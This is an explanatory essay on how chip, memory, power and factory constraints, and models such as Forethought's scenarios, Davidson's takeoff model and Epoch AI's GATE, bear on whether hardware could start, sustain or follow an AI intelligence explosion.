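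A memory shortage was already helping to limit the production of AI chips in 2025. That October, SK Hynix said customers had already reserved all the memory it could make in 2026. High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse because, according to Micron, it uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. New plants will take years to ease the shortage. Micron began building one in Idaho in 2023 and expected it to produce its first wafers in mid-2027.

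Electricity can take longer to arrange than chips. American power plants that started operating in 2023 had typically applied to connect to the grid almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, up from less than two years for plants completed in 2008. Some AI companies therefore generate their own power with gas turbines, but by late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had sold nearly all the turbines it could make through 2028. A company short of electricity could double its computing power with chips that do twice as much work per watt, provided it can get enough of them.

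### Physical, commercial and regulatory delays

Some of the waiting is physical. Wafers have to go through chemical steps in order, and a shorter ageing test would need a better theory of how chips wear out. But wafers typically spend more than half their time in the fab waiting for a machine, and this part is a commercial choice. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time at a machine, including the wait, is

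processing time / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 90% it is ten times the processing time, and at 80% only five times. Fabs schedule their work better than this model assumes, but they do keep expensive machines as busy as they can. A fab with 12.5% more machines could produce the same output at 80% as at 90%, with much shorter queues. Customers can already pay for urgent wafers, called hot lots, to go to the front.

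Another commercial cause of delay is that suppliers fear overbuilding. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 and cut their spending on new capacity just before demand from AI rose sharply. Turbine makers remember a boom around 2000 that left them with too many factories. An AI company could shorten such delays by paying in advance or taking on some of the risk, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC did when they helped pay for ASML's research.

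Regulation mainly slows construction and power supply. Micron announced a large memory plant in New York State in October 2022 but did not break ground until January 2026, after a long environmental review. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and blamed permits as well as a shortage of workers. In Memphis, xAI started running gas turbines before it had air-pollution permits, which saved time but led to a dispute with environmental groups. Export controls instead determine who gets chipmaking equipment. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has not granted a licence.

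Governments can remove regulatory delays faster than engineers can remove physical ones. In October 2024, for example, the United States exempted many subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review. That can let construction start sooner, but builders still have to install the machines, and the first wafers still take months to process.

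## How fast hardware could feed an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less, whereas a new chip takes about a year to go from tape-out to a working data centre. Hardware could still start such an explosion, sustain one that better software had begun, or multiply its effects afterwards.

Hardware can start an intelligence explosion only if software research can't accelerate by itself, because otherwise software would start one first. AI must also take over most chip research, and perhaps chip production, before it is far above human ability. Even then, growth would be slow at first. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so fitting three years of progress into six months would require a thousandfold increase. A loop in which every improvement spends a year in production can't grow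 that fast. It would produce fast industrial growth at first, and an explosion only after AI had shortened the delays.

Better chips have to arrive around the time software progress slows to sustain an explosion. Suppose AI improves software 1,000-fold in six months, and then progress stalls for lack of compute to run experiments. If AI finishes designing a better chip in month 3 and production takes a year, the chip arrives in month 15, after a nine-month lull. Fabs must also make enough of the new chips to add substantially to the existing stock.

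The easiest role for hardware is to follow an intelligence explosion, because chip research doesn't have to accelerate at all. In this case, software must produce superhuman AI on existing chips, and hardware then determines how many copies can run. A new substrate that only a superhuman AI could invent would have to come at this stage, since the AI must exist first.

### Why software would probably come first

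Chan and colleagues, 22 researchers including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expect software to lead partly because AI is improving so quickly at software research. According to Anthropic figures they cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its R&D work that AI did largely by itself, with only broad human oversight, also grew, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chip research has no comparable record, and AI developers lack access to most of the chip companies' data.

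Their other reason is that new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. New processes and factories do take years, but a new chip design that an existing fab can make takes less time. Software progress also involves delays, since training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Software could still go through several cycles of improvement before the first AI-designed chip was ready.

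Software would move first, but it may not be enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. If large experiments are unavoidable, software research will need more chips almost from the beginning. Chan and colleagues conclude that hardware improvements could make an explosion more likely, and name chip design and robotics as areas where AI could contribute.

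### Forethought's three scenarios

In Forethought's gradual scenario, advances in software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate. AI improves at about the pace of 2020–2024 while AI and robots take over building and running chip factories. More chips then run more AI, which directs more robots, which build more factories. Growth is slow at first because factories take years to build, but there is so much room to expand that doubling times eventually fall to months or less. Hardware starts the explosion in this scenario, which assumes that robots can do the physical work throughout the supply chain.

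The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude. That equals three years of progress at the recent rate, or roughly one jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By then, AI is much better at chip research, but it has to wait for fabs to adopt its ideas and, later, for new fabs, so the length of the pause depends mainly on manufacturing. Hardware then drives a second acceleration, which starts somewhat slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast.

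In the rapid scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months. AI becomes good enough to shorten manufacturing delays substantially, so chips begin improving quickly before software progress noticeably slows, and hardware sustains the explosion without a pause.

The rapid scenario therefore needs only about one more GPT-sized jump from software than the bumpy one, but it also assumes that this jump lets AI transform factories within months. Wafers spend more than half their time in the fab waiting for machines, and an AI that controlled the schedule and the budget could easily reduce that wait. Shortening the chemical steps would require experiments in the fab, and Forethought doesn't estimate how many.

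Forethought estimates a 50% chance that progress accelerates if AI improves only software, 75% if it also improves chip technology, and 90% if it also automates chip production. If adding a feedback loop can't stop progress that would accelerate anyway, these estimates imply a 25% chance that acceleration needs better chip technology but not automated production, a 15% chance that it needs both, and a 10% chance that it doesn't happen even with both. Hardware would therefore be essential in about 44% of the cases where progress accelerates (40 out of 90).

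Forethought expects AI to automate the fastest parts of each loop first and then use its new abilities to speed up the others, so it doesn't expect the slowest part to set the loop's pace. In chip technology, it expects chip design and ASML's research to contribute more than basic materials science, which can take a very long time to affect production. This makes sense for silicon, but a new substrate would usually begin with materials science, so it would probably arrive later than better silicon chips in all three scenarios.

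### Chips that already exist

An explosion could also use hardware that people have built for other purposes. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what happens if computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Once someone develops the software, there is already enough hardware to run many copies. The longer the software takes, the more computing power is available when it arrives. If the software were ready before the hardware, the first human-level AI might need one of the world's largest computers, and the number of copies would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper.

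The chips used to train a present-day language model can run many copies of it afterwards. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, while generating a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model on 2 trillion tokens could therefore generate 6 trillion tokens with the finished model. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, the figure Chan and colleagues use, that is 12 million days of work. If training took 90 days, the same chips could then do the work of about 130,000 researchers, assuming the model was as good as a human researcher.

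A company could move chips from serving customers to research if it was willing to lose the revenue. Hardware therefore has a large influence on an explosion even if the hardware loops contribute nothing, because the chips already installed determine the size of the first AI workforce. A sudden start also doesn't require a new substrate.

### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the American economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, possibly within weeks or even hours. He compared an AI that improves itself to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer for weeks. Once each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that a modest improvement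 in an AI's design might have very large effects. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans can do vastly more.

On this view, new hardware comes late and by a quick route, such as the made-to-order proteins described earlier. The reactor analogy works well for software, where the next cycle can start at once, but less well for chips. The uranium was already in the reactor, whereas an AI that needed better processors would have to wait for each new generation.

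Hanson expected growth to spread across the economy. Different organisations develop the many tools and kinds of knowledge that a capable AI needs, and a project that is ahead in one area usually gains by trading with the others. Hardware supports his case, because no AI company makes its own lithography machines, memory and power stations. If an explosion needed new chips, the project behind it would have to deal with hundreds of suppliers, who would notice the orders and share in the profits.

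Hanson expected this growth to be fast. In 2000 he described the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The two transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of about 280 and 60. A third transition of similar size would shorten it to between three weeks and three months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this work points to possible explosive growth around the middle of this century. But two past transitions are very little evidence for a third, and the historical output figures are rough reconstructions.

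In a 2025 essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation across the economy. They argued that formal research has contributed less to past growth than many people assume, and that much of that growth came from giving workers more machines and buildings. They also thought that an AI able to do everything a researcher does could probably do most other jobs. If so, AI would be expanding factories and power supplies before it had fully automated research, and hardware would contribute to an intelligence explosion from the start.

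Anthropic's figures suggest that AI research is being automated sooner than most other work. But 26% is far from all of AI research, and if the last tasks take years to automate, the rest of the economy may have time to catch up.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify these feedback loops with a model. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, explains the model's central assumption that AI becomes steadily more capable with more training compute. As AI improves, it can take over a growing share of human work, including software and hardware research. Better chips and algorithms then make the next, larger training run cheaper, and the growing value of AI attracts more investment. The model also assumes a delay of about a year between the design of a new chip and its use.

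Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's main result, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the assumptions and see the effect.

The result depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. Davidson's central guess was about four orders of magnitude, which would take four years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year. In the model, automation speeds up both hardware and software progress, so the transition takes less time. If the gap were only one order of magnitude, AI could close it in about a year, before most hardware designed during that time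 had reached a data centre.

Davidson's later work gives software a larger role. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which he wrote with Daniel Eth for Forethought in 2025, argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, with no additional computing power. The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, described earlier, also includes hardware. They found that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

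### Hardware in the GATE model

Epoch AI's own economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), follows money from investment to chips, from chips to automation, and from automation back to investment. It treats hardware and software research in almost the same way, with one important difference. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new ones. In simplified form, the growth rate of effective compute is

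growth in software efficiency + new chips as a share of the stock − depreciation.

Suppose spending on new chips adds 60% to the stock of compute each year. In the model, the stock depreciates by about 30% a year as chips fail or become obsolete, so compute grows by 30%. If chips provide twice as much compute for the same price, the same spending adds 120% and growth rises to 90%. If software becomes twice as efficient, the whole stock can immediately do twice as much work.

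Expanding quickly also costs more per unit, because suppliers have to build factories in a hurry. If compute would grow by a fraction x in a year, each unit costs

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

times as much as it would with very slow growth. The constants a and χ (chi) set how severe the shortage is, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

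| Compute added in a year, relative to the stock | Cost per unit, relative to very slow growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |
| 900% | 37 times |

This probably makes AI-designed chips look less useful than they would be. The formula counts the compute that owners add, whether it comes from more chips or better ones, so a tenfold better chip made in the same fabs would raise costs as if the industry had built ten times as many fabs. The main advantage of a better design is that it can avoid much of that construction.

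GATE also limits progress. The pace of hardware research is proportional to the orders of magnitude of improvement left, so if chips can improve 100-fold in total, the first tenfold gain halves the pace. A separate heat limit caps the world's compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. That is the output of nearly 7 quadrillion H100s, so the cap hardly affects the early years of an explosion.

When it released the model, Epoch AI reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level then. While AI was automating work, the economy would grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This assumes that enough compute and innovation eventually make every task automatable.

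Some of the model's results are clearly unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that under the default settings, the recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, far above the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies have since reached. Potlogea and Ho also considered the model's 23% growth rate for 2027 extremely unlikely. Three optional settings make the results less extreme by assuming that developers capture only part of AI's value, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that displaced workers don't find new jobs. With all three switched on, the modeled economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

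Growth continues in the model even with several added obstacles, which is the more informative finding. The size of the effect remains very uncertain, and Epoch AI stresses that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* still listed calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

GATE can't show whether software would be enough, either, because, according to Potlogea and Ho, its software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole simulated economy grows by more than 1,000%. Other models leave out hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves separate research sectors for software, hardware and data to future work.

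### Factories built by robots

GATE assumes that AI can replace human labour without robots, which avoids the hardest part of automating chip production. Forethought considers what would happen if robots did that work. Once robots can build more robots and everything those robots need, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If they also improve their own designs, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought therefore gives the chip production loop an 80% chance of accelerating on its own, the highest of the three loops. Shortages of easily mined materials could slow it, but new extraction methods have more than made up for such shortages in the past.

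The time for one doubling matters more at first than whether doublings get shorter. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth, which is roughly 17 doublings:

| Time for each doubling | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 34 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 1 month | 17 months |
| 1 day | 17 days |

Building a fab now takes about two years. If robots doubled the number of fabs every year, compute would at first grow more slowly than it already does at the leading AI developers, which have doubled theirs every six to eight months. But the developers' growth depends on taking a larger share of the world's money, chips and electricity each year, which has to stop eventually. Growth from robot-built fabs could continue after that.

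Robots would also have to expand every part of the supply chain, including the production of mirrors for EUV machines, though AI could redesign the chips to need fewer EUV steps. Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that AI could begin by directing human workers, which would speed up construction before robots were skilled enough to do it. The human workforce can't double every year, so this would help mainly at the start.

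### Molecular manufacturing and fruit flies

Doubling hardware every few days would probably require a different kind of factory. Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems* that a molecular manufacturing system could produce about its own mass in an hour. If such a system could copy itself at that rate and had enough energy and raw material, one gram of machinery would become about a million tonnes after 40 doublings, in less than two days. Nobody has built such a system, and a superhuman AI would have to invent one first. Chan and colleagues list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. If it arrives that way, it can't explain how the explosion starts.

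Forethought uses fruit flies to argue that very fast growth is physically possible. A fly population can double in days, and each fly contains a small brain, so living things can double their computing power in days. Doubling effective compute every day would multiply it by 1,000 in ten days, about 100 times faster than the recent rate. Forethought presents this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast.

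The comparison between fruit flies and chips holds up surprisingly well on the quantity of computation. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million connections between neurons. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain works out to 1 to 10 FLOP per second for each connection, so a fly's brain would perform 50 million to 500 million FLOP per second. Two million to 20 million flies would match the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of an H100. In good conditions a fly population doubles every two or three days, so a single pair could have that many descendants in about two months, while a fab and a packaging plant need about half a year to make a chip.

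But as Forethought acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Its wiring is suited to flying, feeding and mating, not to running a language model. An AI chip needs memory that can hold any set of parameters and billions of transistors that behave almost identically, while a brain can work well with neurons that all differ. Hardware as flexible as a chip may therefore take longer to make. Flies also eat yeast and fruit that already contain many of the molecules they need, so their reproduction is more like final assembly than a whole supply chain.

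Forethought replies that evolution probably didn't find the fastest possible way to copy computing power, and that machines designed for the purpose might be faster. This is plausible because flies also have to survive in the wild. Among animals, however, more capable brains take longer to produce. Human brains, the only ones that have designed chips, take about two decades to mature, although much of that time is spent learning, which an AI can skip by copying its parameters.

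Forethought is less confident about chips. It says chip technology might double as quickly as software if factories could make a chip in a day. Processing an advanced wafer now takes 14 to 20 weeks, so this step would have to become 100 to 140 times faster, not counting the time for packaging, testing and installation.
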